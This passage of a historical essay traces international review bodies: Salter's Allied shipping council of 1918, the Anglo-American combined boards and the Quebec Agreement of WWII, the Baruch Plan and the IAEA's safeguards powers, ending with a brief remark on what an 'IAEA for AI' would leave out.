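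Salter reports that Britain held the penalty in reserve and never enforced it. At first Britain could hardly have enforced it fairly, because it knew the allies' programmes but not how urgent the underlying needs were. It exerted "continuous British pressure rather than real control". Salter says this pressure still produced some economies in the use of ships and considerable reductions in the programmes. He gives no figure for the reductions, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from that of persuasion or shortage.

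The threat probably worked because a ministry that refused to cut its imports would go short anyway, as there were not enough ships to carry them. Without an agreed plan, the shortages would come at random and without warning. Haig, by contrast, had lost nothing by refusing to contribute to the general reserve.

Britain also accepted cuts to its own imports, which were 700,000 tons lower in June than in May, mainly because it had lent ships to its allies and given up cargo space to American troops. Its demands for restraint would have been less persuasive if it had exempted itself.

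### Coal for Italy

Italy mined almost no coal. It had imported 11 million tons in 1913 and had since cut its consumption by more than a third. In 1917 it received only about 440,000 tons a month and covered the shortfall from its reserves, which had run out by early 1918.

| Italian coal | Tons a month |
|---|---|
| Average imports in 1917 | 440,000 |
| Italy's stated need | 800,000 |
| Italy's stated bare minimum | 690,000 |
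| Amount the Allied officials accepted | 600,000 |
| Dispatched in the first full month of the new arrangement | 625,000 |
| Average dispatched over eight months | about 595,000 |

The officials examined the Italian claim alongside the other programmes that would lose ships to it. A British general, Sir Philip Nash, had also looked into Italy's position for his government and confirmed that it was extremely serious. The officials settled on 600,000 tons, about what Italy had been burning with the help of its reserves. This was a quarter less than Italy had requested but more than a third above what it had actually been receiving.

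Carrying the extra 160,000 tons a month from Britain would have tied up nearly half a million tons of shipping. Instead, the coal, shipping and railway authorities of Britain, France and Italy arranged an exchange that saved shipping no government could have saved alone. French mines would send 350,000 tons a month to Italy, mostly by rail, and Britain would replace it with coal shipped across the Channel. Britain would also send Italy 250,000 tons, of which 100,000 would go by sea to a port in western France and then by rail.

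The Council could not settle the emergency by itself. In a cable of 26 March, *Raymond B. Stevens, Vice-Chairman, Shipping Board, and Representative, Allied Maritime Transport Council*, Stevens (1918) reported that the first deliveries required Atlantic steamers to leave their normal work for one voyage to carry coal to France, which would delay imports that everyone considered indispensable. Because this broke other commitments, the ministers took the matter to the Supreme War Council. According to Stevens, Clemenceau did not at first grasp how serious the shortage was, and the Supreme War Council's first decision was ambiguous, but he and Lloyd George corrected it in a memorandum.

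Over the eight months to November, the Allies dispatched 4.76 million tons of coal to Italy of a planned 4.8 million, though some was lost to submarines and accidents at sea. France bore much of the burden. The German offensive disrupted its railways and threatened its northern mines, and its ports could not handle all the coal meant to replace what it sent to Italy. It received about 1.37 million tons a month from Britain, compared with 1.5 million in 1917. Salter calls the coal France sent to Italy in effect a gift.

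### Officials in direct contact

Salter drew a general theory from this experience. Before the war, a question from the French commerce ministry to the British Board of Trade went through an embassy and the Foreign Office, and the answer came back the same way. By the time governments negotiated, each had usually worked out its own policy, got cabinet approval and staked its prestige on the result. They could then settle only by bargaining, and the stronger side tended to win.

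Salter thought it far easier to adjust policies "in the actual process of formation". If the officials who advised the ministers knew and trusted one another, they could explain their difficulties before anyone had taken a public position. Each would argue for his country in London and for the Allies at home. Salter recognised that this raised awkward questions of loyalty, because the officials had to decide how much of their government's unfinished thinking to share with foreigners. He also insisted that they keep authority, or at least strong influence, in their own departments, because an official who had become purely international could no longer get anything done at home.

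The Council's record gives this theory some support. Some of the savings came from sharing information. Italy was using fast passenger liners to carry food while Britain and America were moving troops in less suitable ships. When officials noticed this, they swapped the ships' tasks, and everyone gained. The failed committee of January 1917 also supports Salter's case, since it faced the same enemy and Britain was just as dominant in shipping, but it lacked the right people. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the worst of the submarine campaign had not begun by then and national controls were still weak.

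Events after the Armistice suggest that contact alone was not enough. The Executive kept its habits of trust but lost most of its influence almost at once. Salter explains that the common enemy had gone and money had again become a tighter limit than ships. Italy's coal deliveries fell to about 346,000 tons in the second month of peace, mainly because Britain was producing less. New agreements guaranteed France and Italy a set amount of British shipping but ended joint responsibility for their import programmes.

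Britain's dominance also made the system easier to run than it would have been among equals. Salter concedes that, for all the discussion in the committees, one government could impose a programme it considered reasonable by refusing ships. The founders had expected America to become a second supplier, so that the two countries would have needed to reach real agreement. But after the German offensive the United States sent two million soldiers to France by the autumn, twice as many as it had planned to send by the end of the year, and needed ships itself. In October the Council confirmed or authorised about 500,000 tons of extra shipping for the American army's supplies, which left less for European imports.

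American membership remained tentative for most of this time. The Office of the Historian records that the United States refused to join the proposed Allied arrangement for chartering neutral ships. The United States also took time to open its imports to examination. The Office of the Historian's *Third meeting of the Allied Maritime Transport Council, August 29–30* lists an Allied request for this and a commitment by the US secretary of war at around the time of the fourth meeting. An encyclopedia entry, *Allied Maritime Transport Council*, dates formal American membership only from 1 October 1918. Washington ordered severe cuts in its imports shortly before the Armistice. Salter was convinced that the system would have survived having two suppliers, though it never had to do so.

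During the war, the full procedure, from committee review to the allocation of ships, covered all food for only about two and a half months. It had only just begun for munitions when the war ended, and it never fully reached civilian raw materials. Two days after the Armistice, Britain proposed turning the Council into a general economic council for the transition to peace. The American government preferred to close the wartime bodies and create new ones where necessary. The Council held its last meeting on 10 March 1919 and was formally dissolved on 7 April, which probably explains why accounts give either month as its end. A new Supreme Economic Council took over its work. By Salter's account, the new council was almost exactly the body he and his colleagues had proposed in November, but it was set up three months late and without a staff used to working together.

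## The Anglo-American boards of the Second World War and the atomic bomb

Arthur Salter and Jean Monnet, who had helped run the Allied shipping system in 1918, were both in Washington in 1942 as Britain and the United States built a much larger set of joint bodies. These covered weapons, ships, raw materials, food and factory production. This time Britain was short of tanks, aircraft and merchant ships, and only the United States could make enough of them, so the Americans had most of the leverage.

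Roosevelt and Churchill founded the system at the Arcadia conference in Washington, which ended on 14 January 1942. Its central body was the Combined Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the heads of the British and American armed services. According to *‘Not on a purely nationalistic basis’* (Bottelier, 2020), a study of the alliance's planners, the committee was to recommend what the two countries' forces needed, direct the distribution of weapons and settle priorities for overseas shipments. The full committee met only at the big wartime conferences. In between, a British mission under Field Marshal Sir John Dill met the American chiefs every week in Washington.

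Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands asked for seats on the committee because the first Allied command under it covered their part of the world. The planners refused because they thought more members would slow decisions. In the new vocabulary, "combined" meant British and American together, while "joint" meant the services of a single country, as in the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

### What the founding texts gave the boards

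The boards' founding texts are short. The January 1942 texts, in the Office of the Historian's *Joint Memorandum of the President and the Prime Minister* (1942), treat both countries' weapons and ships as pooled and require a full exchange of information, but leave most of the orders to national authorities. Two more boards followed in June, under the texts in Roosevelt's *Memoranda on Combined Production and Resources Board and Combined Food Board* (1942).

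| Combined board | Founded | Task | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions Assignments | January 1942 | Advise on who receives finished weapons | The armed services, under the Combined Chiefs |
| Shipping Adjustment | January 1942 | Bring the two shipping policies into harmony | "Solely" the two national shipping authorities |
| Raw Materials | January 1942 | Plan the use of materials and recommend action | All departments of both governments |
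| Production and Resources | June 1942 | Merge the two production programmes | The two national production ministries |
| Food | June 1942 | Investigate, plan and recommend | The two governments |

Only the Raw Materials Board's text came close to giving a board the power to command. Under it, both governments' departments "shall" carry out the board's recommendations, although the British member still acted on his minister's instructions. This requirement worked much as written in London, because departments there carried out what the prime minister had agreed. *Studies of Overseas Supply* (Hall, Wrigley and Scott, 1956), a British official history, reports that it had little force in Washington. The office that ran Lend-Lease, the programme under which America supplied its allies without immediate payment, rested on an Act of Congress, and British officials in Washington soon warned London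 that the board could not overrule that office.

None of the boards had a budget, and none could sign a contract or buy anything. Neither country could outvote the other. If the munitions committees disagreed, Roosevelt and Churchill were to settle the matter "in agreement".

### How the Allies assigned munitions

The Munitions Assignments Board came closest to real power over what armies received, and the two governments argued about who should control it. According to the Office of the Historian's *United States Minutes* of the Arcadia talks, Churchill described two committees, one in each capital, working through the chiefs of staff. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, objected that he did not see how anyone could run a war properly with two independent agencies allocating weapons. He said strategy then depended on the supply of equipment, so the people who planned operations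 also had to control the equipment.

Marshall largely got his way. Each capital had a board, but both answered to the Combined Chiefs. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's adviser and the Washington board's chairman, explained that the chiefs could alter or reject its recommendations, subject to an appeal to the president. Churchill asked for a month's trial before any announcement of the procedure, and Roosevelt agreed to call the arrangement preliminary. It lasted until November 1945.

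About forty countries and services claimed weapons from the pool. The Washington board handled claims from China and South America, and the London board handled those from the British Empire and the European allies, according to The National Archives' *London Munitions Assignment Board*. Each board gave the other a block of weapons to divide among its own claimants. A British request for American tanks went from the War Office to the British mission in Washington, then to the US War Department, and then to a committee that compared it with rival bids. The board approved the result or arbitrated. It could take back goods that waited more than thirty days for a ship, a limit later raised to forty-five.

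Hall and colleagues compare the process to an auction in which countries bid with evidence of need. In 1942, when almost everything was short, the board made firm assignments for only one month ahead and tentative ones for two more. Even when the US Army had included a British order in its production programme, Britain could not count on delivery. The Soviet Union, by contrast, received fixed quantities under separate protocols, which took priority.

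The common pool was also smaller than its name suggests. Bottelier notes that in practice only the surplus above each country's own needs went abroad. In May 1942 the Washington committee for ground equipment dealt with 449 American products, 228 of them for the US Army alone. Still, Marshall told the Arcadia meeting that many American units were already short of equipment because the army had sent it where the need was greater. The assignment system could therefore change what an army received but had much less effect on what a country planned to make.

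### The attempt at a single production programme

The Combined Production and Resources Board was supposed to merge the American and British production programmes into "a single integrated program" that fitted Allied strategy. Its members were Donald Nelson, head of the US War Production Board, and Oliver Lyttelton, the British minister of production. Canada joined in November 1942.

American production plans needed a check. Roosevelt's targets assumed output worth $40 billion in 1942 and $75 billion in 1943, but the departments' own demands raised the totals to $62 billion and $110 billion. The programme for 1943 included 77,000 tanks, but American factories eventually made 29,497. Hall (1955), in *North American Supply*, another British official history, explains that London was alarmed because the US Army's inflated orders could absorb most of the output and deliveries to the Soviet Union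 would take much of the rest, leaving Britain with whatever remained.

The board proposed to base production on military plans. The Combined Chiefs would draw up an order of battle, a list of the forces each country meant to have in the field on a given date. Planners would work out the weapons these forces needed, compare the quantities with planned production and adjust the factories' orders. At its first meeting, on 17 June 1942, the board asked for two statements, one of the weapons needed by the end of 1942 and one of those needed by the end of 1943 for the campaigns of 1944. The Combined Chiefs accepted the request the next day, and Lyttelton went home believing all was well.

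The British chiefs had already listed about 53 infantry divisions, 21 armoured divisions and 6,700 front-line aircraft for April 1943, and they soon produced a list for 1944. The American figures for April 1943 came together too slowly to affect production in 1942. In August Roosevelt promised to get the remaining American figures, but on 8 September the board learned that the US Joint Chiefs had declined, saying that an order of battle was not feasible while they were still organising their forces.

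The Joint Chiefs instead proposed counting the troops that ships could carry and supply overseas, then adding all the forces needed for training, reserves and the defence of the Western Hemisphere. These added forces had no connection to any planned operation, so the board could not have told whether an order was necessary or padded.

The Joint Chiefs had a partial excuse, because the two countries had not agreed where to fight in 1943 and 1944. In December the combined planners gave this as their reason for making no further progress. But the British staffs had produced estimates under the same uncertainty. Lyttelton blamed the gap between soldiers and civilians in Washington, which had no war cabinet to bring them together. On paper the board could reshape two war economies, but it failed at the most basic power, receiving information. Its founding text obliged the Combined Chiefs to keep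 it informed of military requirements, yet it never received the combined statement on which its work depended.

Churchill appealed to Roosevelt on 4 October, pointing out that the combined programme for 1943 provided 87,000 tanks, enough for 200 armoured divisions with full reserves. It also provided 22 billion rounds of ammunition, whereas the Middle East campaigns had so far used 200 million. Roosevelt agreed that someone should re-examine such figures, but gave the job to the Combined Chiefs and the munitions board. He thought the production board should analyse total requirements, not specific ones.

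By then the American government was cutting its own programme. Roosevelt had ordered a full review at the end of August. The War Production Board then estimated that the country could make $75 billion worth of goods in 1943, against plans for about $93 billion. In October Roosevelt lowered the aircraft target from 100,000 to 82,000 and planned more escort vessels and merchant ships. British ministers worried that the cuts would fall on their share. They were about to divide Britain's last reserves of labour between the forces and the factories, and needed to know what America would send to do so sensibly.

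Lyttelton returned to Washington in November and negotiated directly with the administration rather than through the board he sat on. He obtained a promise of 9,212 aircraft for 1943 and accepted a one-quarter cut in Britain's requests for army equipment, matching the cut in American programmes. Both governments treated these agreements as open to revision. Hall concludes that each country adjusted its programmes unilaterally, after consulting the other.

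The board had some success with narrower problems. It ruled that British orders for parts and weapons that only British forces used should have the same priority as American orders of equal strategic importance. In April 1943 its chairman warned of a shortage of steel plate, and steel allocations fell by 15 per cent for the armed services and by 10 per cent for Britain and Canada. Hall also thinks the board's failed request contributed to Roosevelt's order in October 1942 for closer scrutiny of service demands.

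The board's staff had little room to act against a national service. In August 1942 General Henry Aurand, the American officer who headed the staff, redirected 15,000 tons of steel from the US Army to Britain at Nelson's urging. Bottelier reports that Aurand did not consult his army superior and lost the post within a week. Aurand said he lost it because his view was too objective and not American enough.

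### The case for the boards

Bottelier nevertheless regards the boards as a serious experiment in running a war internationally. Many planners believed that the needs of Allied strategy should come before those of any one country. General James Burns, who ran the munitions board's staff, wanted secretariats that were "international and impartial". On this view, the worst obstacles were quarrels inside the American government, so the boards' failures are weaker evidence that two nations cannot plan together. Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international politics who was generally sceptical of such schemes, acknowledged in 1948 that the Combined Chiefs and the boards were real cases of states giving up some sovereignty.

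The Raw Materials Board is the best evidence for this view. It issued 457 decisions, and its American and British members both said publicly that governments carried them out. Hall and colleagues concede that some were not carried out, but consider the record impressive. They quote a staff member who thought the two economies were "completely integrated" by 1944, when the two countries' lists of top-priority products were almost identical. Hall had worked in the British raw materials mission, so he was judging a system he had helped to run.

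The method resembled Salter's in 1918. British and American officials responsible for the same material worked in adjoining rooms, jointly gathered the figures and cleared each proposal with the departments before the board adopted it. The collaboration also led to a shared screw thread, according to an essay in VQR, an American quarterly, written near the end of the war. British and American screws had different threads, so repair trucks at the front had to carry two sets of parts. After many transatlantic meetings, engineers settled in 1944 on a compromise with rounded peaks and pointed valleys.

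These were real achievements, but the high rate of compliance is weak evidence that the board could amend national plans, since the departments had usually agreed to a recommendation before the board made it. Britain also had more to offer on this board than on the others, because the Commonwealth supplied much of the chromium, mica, tin, rubber and other materials that American industry needed. On the Production Board, Britain had few manufactured goods to spare and nothing comparable to bargain with.

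The boards also had very few members. VQR suggested that they could become the nucleus of the United Nations' Economic and Social Council, but questioned whether they could still act quickly with eighteen members. The governments closed most of the boards at the end of 1945 and the Food Board in June 1946.

### The Quebec Agreement

Britain obtained a right concerning the atomic bomb that none of the supply boards had given it. Scientists in both countries had worked on the weapon, which the British code-named Tube Alloys, but cooperation had broken down by early 1943. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* shows that Churchill asked Hopkins in February to resume it and asked again for a reply in March. Britain could not easily build large plants during the war.

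Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent". The second promise gave each ally a consent right, which was in form a veto, near the top of the ladder of powers. But it applied only to the use of the bomb and did not let Britain stop the United States from building one.

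The agreement also created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with American, British and Canadian members. Subject to the control of their governments, the members were to agree on the programme of work in the United States and Britain, keep it under review and allocate scarce materials. On paper, the committee was the closest thing in either world war to an international body reviewing the development of a new weapon, although all its members belonged to the alliance building the bomb.

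The rules gave Britain less access to information than the committee's mandate suggests. Committee members and their immediate advisers could exchange everything, and scientists working on the same part of the project could share their research. But the committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information on the design, construction and operation of large plants. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department memorandum by Arneson, Britain also agreed to accept whatever post-war industrial benefits the American president considered fair. The agreement justified this on the grounds that the United States carried the heavier burden of production.

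### What British consent was worth

The committee considered the consent clause at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first atomic bomb test. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson said that Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, and added that Churchill might want to discuss it with President Truman at their coming meeting in Germany. The committee noted that both governments agreed. The extracts published in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record no British question about the target, the date or any warning to Japan.

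The record shows that American officials took the clause seriously enough to obtain Britain's consent and write it down, but not that Britain could have stopped the attack. Truman later wrote in his memoirs, in a passage reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note*, that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb "was up to me". Strictly speaking, this is compatible with the agreement, because Britain had consented to the bomb's use against Japan and had left the rest to him.

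Britain never refused consent, so the right was never tested. The United States had the bombs, the aircraft and a strong wish to end the war, and Britain depended on American help to fight it. Britain could have protested, and ignoring its closest ally would have harmed the United States politically, but the agreement set no other penalty. The right probably guaranteed that Britain would be asked, which had some value, but it is doubtful that a refusal would have stopped the United States.

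Secrecy further weakened the right, because a government that broke the promise in 1945 would not have had to explain itself to a public unaware of it. Neither Parliament nor Congress had debated the promise, and the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943) lists the command paper containing the text under 1954.

### How Britain lost the right

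In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what this meant. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, thought Britain was entitled to American help with its own reactors because it had given up such work at home during the war. Truman replied that he had meant basic science and had never promised designs for a plutonium plant.

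The Combined Policy Committee's talks on the dispute ended in April 1946 without an agreement. Arneson recounts that the American members had argued early that year that the UN Charter would require the governments to register any new agreement, and that publicity could harm the ongoing talks on international control of atomic energy. They also worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. That summer Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, which sharply restricted what American officials could share with any foreign country.

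Uranium ore was the one thing Britain had that the United States wanted. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split newly available supplies equally. Britain built up far more than it could yet use, while the American programme ran short. When the United States reopened talks in November 1947, its aims included obtaining the British stockpile and a larger share of the ore from the Belgian Congo. It also wanted to "tidy up" the wartime agreements.

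The talks produced the modus vivendi of 7 January 1948, a working arrangement recorded as a minute of the Combined Policy Committee. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. An American report on the talks, published by the Office of the Historian, welcomed the removal of "embarrassing political provisions such as that in the case of the bomb". The committee continued, mainly to allocate ore and oversee cooperation.

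In return, the United States agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson acknowledges that the United States shared less than Britain would have liked, and blames the 1946 Act. The United States consistently received most of the available ore. Britain's uranium, rather than its veto over the bomb, had led the Americans to resume negotiations after eighteen months of deadlock.

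## International control of atomic energy, from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

While Britain and the United States argued over their wartime promises, both were also proposing to bring atomic energy under the United Nations. The statement that Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed in November 1945 also called for a UN commission on the subject. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946. The American government proposed placing the dangerous parts of the industry under an international authority, which would have left no national programmes in those parts to review. The plan had effectively failed within a year. A decade later governments created a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear work in most of the world but has no authority over the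 main nuclear arsenals.

### The case against relying on inspection

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee on the international control of atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee passed the problem to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The consultants toured the bomb plants, worked for seven weeks and delivered what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

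In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that it would not be a sufficient safeguard for countries to promise not to build atomic bombs and for inspectors to check that they kept the promise. This was the common idea at the time, and the consultants had started with it themselves. Much of the work needed to produce atomic power is also needed to produce a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant could see what it was making but would have to rely largely on the government's word about what it meant to do with the product.

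The consultants also doubted that anyone could run such a system. A single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs, would require an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants thought that few able people would want a job looking for bad faith. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting, and would be unable to search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

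The Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered national rivalry the worst problem. It argued that if every government could run plants that were a short step from bomb-making, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give each a reason to start secret work.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or run every activity that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining uranium, turning it into explosive material, and building the weapon. The Authority would also do research, including on explosives, so that its staff could recognise new dangers. This arrangement would make inspection much easier. Inspectors would no longer need to know why a country had opened a uranium mine, because any mine that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal and a warning sign.

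Countries and companies could keep the safer work, such as medical tracers and small research reactors. The consultants also put some power reactors in this group, if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be very hard to turn into a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these early plans, notes that such denaturing is not technically possible. The mistake was serious because the consultants had expected about half of all atomic power to come from these reactors. They did say that the line between safe and dangerous work would move as the science changed, and that the Authority would have to keep redrawing it.

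As a safeguard in case the plan collapsed, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would reveal its intentions and still have no monopoly. The drawback was that this would put plants in countries that had none. That June, the American government estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant could do it in twelve months.

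### Baruch's additions and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan, but soon regretted the choice. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority and its control of dangerous plants but left the arrangements for mining more open, which Zaidi and Dafoe read as a shift towards private industry.

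Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed by the treaty, for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty. Baruch insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy.

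Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this dispute was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Council's rules said. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same argument publicly in September. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had promoted his position so heavily to the American public that he had little room to compromise.

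The critics were probably right about punishing a great power. But the commission's eventual report also recommended that no government should have "any right of 'veto'" over the control agency's work, according to an extract held by the National Library of New Zealand. Without that rule, a state could have blocked routine decisions about its own mines and plants.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which proposed to ban the bomb first. His plan distributed the risks very differently from the Baruch Plan. According to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), states would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy existing stocks within three months. A committee would work out methods of policing and sanctions.

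| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Opening step | A treaty creates the Authority, which surveys the world's uranium and thorium | States ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States stops production and disposes of its stock once controls are working | The United States destroys its stock within three months |
| Access to Soviet territory | Begins early, with the survey of raw materials | Depends on controls still to be negotiated |
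| Penalties | No permanent member can veto them | The Security Council's veto still applies |

In July Gromyko denied that the Soviet government wanted to leave violators to their own national courts. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that the Security Council could impose sanctions but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, found this stance weak and warned Moscow in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether.

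Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin approved the idea on 9 November. But Molotov put the new bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The vote and the failure

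On 30 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko objected that the report placed control outside the Security Council system, amounted to a revision of the Charter on the veto, and did not make prohibition the first step, according to that day's cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations. The vote took place in the commission, where no member had a veto, and not in the Security Council, as Zaidi and Dafoe state. The report then went to the Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

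The argument continued for three more years. The Soviet Union later dropped one of its original conditions by offering to bring in prohibition and control at the same time, but there was still no agreement. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, according to an ICAAD chronology. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

One explanation for the failure is the order in which each side would have had to give things up. Wallace argued that the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with: how far its research had got and how much uranium it had. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to reveal both early, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bombers. If the Americans disliked what they learned, they could walk away having lost little. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a literature review,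 cites the related view that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

The Soviet sequence was no fairer, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American officials already feared the Soviet army in Europe, while their own forces there were rapidly going home. Even the first technical disclosures worried Acheson's committee, which estimated that they might shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by up to a year.

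A better schedule might have narrowed this gap, but no schedule could have resolved the two sides' conflict over access. Inspection thorough enough to convince the United States that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb project would have exposed much of the rest of Soviet industry and defence. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any level of monitoring could have reassured one side without seeming intolerably dangerous to the other.

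It is also doubtful that either government wanted a deal on terms the other could accept. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime project, signed the committee's favourable letter on the consultants' report, but he believed the United States could safely give up the bomb only after war itself had been enforceably outlawed. He and many other officials also expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they saw little urgency in trading it away.

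Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that clearer policymaking would probably not have prevented it. This seems right. The United States also lacked the leverage that Britain had in 1918, when France and Italy could not replace British ships. The Soviet Union could do without American help. It had spies in the American project, and its secret police had an official American account of the bomb's development translated and printed in 30,000 copies.

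### What the IAEA may examine and approve

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in 1953, in a much less demanding form. Countries would keep their own nuclear industries, and the agency would help them with civilian projects while checking that nobody used its help for weapons. The Statute of the IAEA, which came into force in 1957, requires the Agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose.

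A little of the 1946 plan survived in the IAEA's Statute. Members may deposit nuclear material with the Agency, which must avoid concentrating large amounts in one country. But members deposit only what "they deem advisable", and the Agency has never become the world's main supplier. It must also respect "the sovereign rights of States". Its safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons, originally covered only what the Agency had supplied and whatever else governments asked it to cover.

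Within those limits, the Statute gives the Agency real powers of review. A state that wants help with a project must explain its purpose and extent. The Agency may send experts to examine the project, and its Board of Governors considers whether the project is useful and feasible and whether the state has adequate plans and money. If the Board is unconvinced, it can refuse to help.

Article XII of the IAEA Statute, as printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), lets the Agency examine the design of nuclear facilities, including reactors, and decide whether to approve it. The Agency may consider only whether the design would "further any military purpose", whether it meets health and safety standards, and whether it allows effective safeguards. It therefore cannot reject a reactor for being too expensive or for giving a country more electricity than it needs. But if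 it withholds approval on one of the permitted grounds, the state would have to change the design before going ahead.

This power is narrower than the article's wording suggests. The Agency holds the rights in Article XII "to the extent relevant" to a project or arrangement that it is to safeguard (IAEA document reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Most inspections now take place under agreements linked to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. The IAEA's model for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, requires states to submit design information and lets the Agency examine and verify it to plan inspections, but does not let the Agency reject a design.

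The Agency now receives the designs of new nuclear plants earlier than it used to. States could once wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived at a plant to report its design, and by then construction was nearly complete. In 1992 the Board asked them to report as soon as they decided to build.

The consultants of 1946 would probably have called this system unworkable, since it relies on inspecting plants that remain in national hands. The IAEA runs it worldwide with a few hundred inspectors, who use seals, cameras and measurements of nuclear material. The system has not prevented every secret programme, but its record suggests that the consultants were too pessimistic about inspection where a state has agreed not to have nuclear weapons. The harder case they considered was inspection among rivals that all wanted to keep the option of building them.

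### From a finding to the Security Council

When inspectors find that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, they report to the Agency's director general, who sends the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to "remedy forthwith" any non-compliance it finds, and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Under the standard agreement, the Board can also report to the Security Council if the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The Board decides by a majority of members present and voting, so a state under investigation cannot block a finding even if it has a seat.

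The Board can impose only modest penalties on its own. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of supplied materials, and the Agency can suspend the state's membership rights. Anything stronger depends on the Security Council, where the permanent members can still use the veto that Baruch wanted to remove to protect themselves and any other country they choose.

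North Korea's case shows that a country can be reported to the UN Security Council without changing its nuclear programme. In 1993 it refused to let inspectors visit two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste, and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Council. The Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, and in 2006 North Korea tested a bomb. The Council did impose sanctions on Iran, and a deal later set limits on its programme.

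### Weapons programmes and naval reactors

The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. They promise to negotiate on disarmament, but the treaty does not require them to accept safeguards. All five have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities of their choosing to the IAEA. The Agency cannot ask how many warheads they plan to build or object to the number. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, also keep their weapons programmes outside the IAEA's authority. An "IAEA for AI" that copied this arrangement would not cover the leading powers' military programmes.

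Even in states without nuclear weapons, the Agency does not review military plans as such. INFCIRC/153 applies safeguards to material in "all peaceful nuclear activities", solely to verify that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans these states from making nuclear bombs, but not from powering warships with nuclear reactors.

Under paragraph 14 of the document, a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use if it informs the Agency and promises not to use the material in weapons while it is outside safeguards. The two sides must agree on when safeguards stop and resume, and the state must keep the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. But the paragraph expressly rules out a power to review the military programme, since the Agency's agreement "shall not involve any approval or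 classified knowledge of the military activity".

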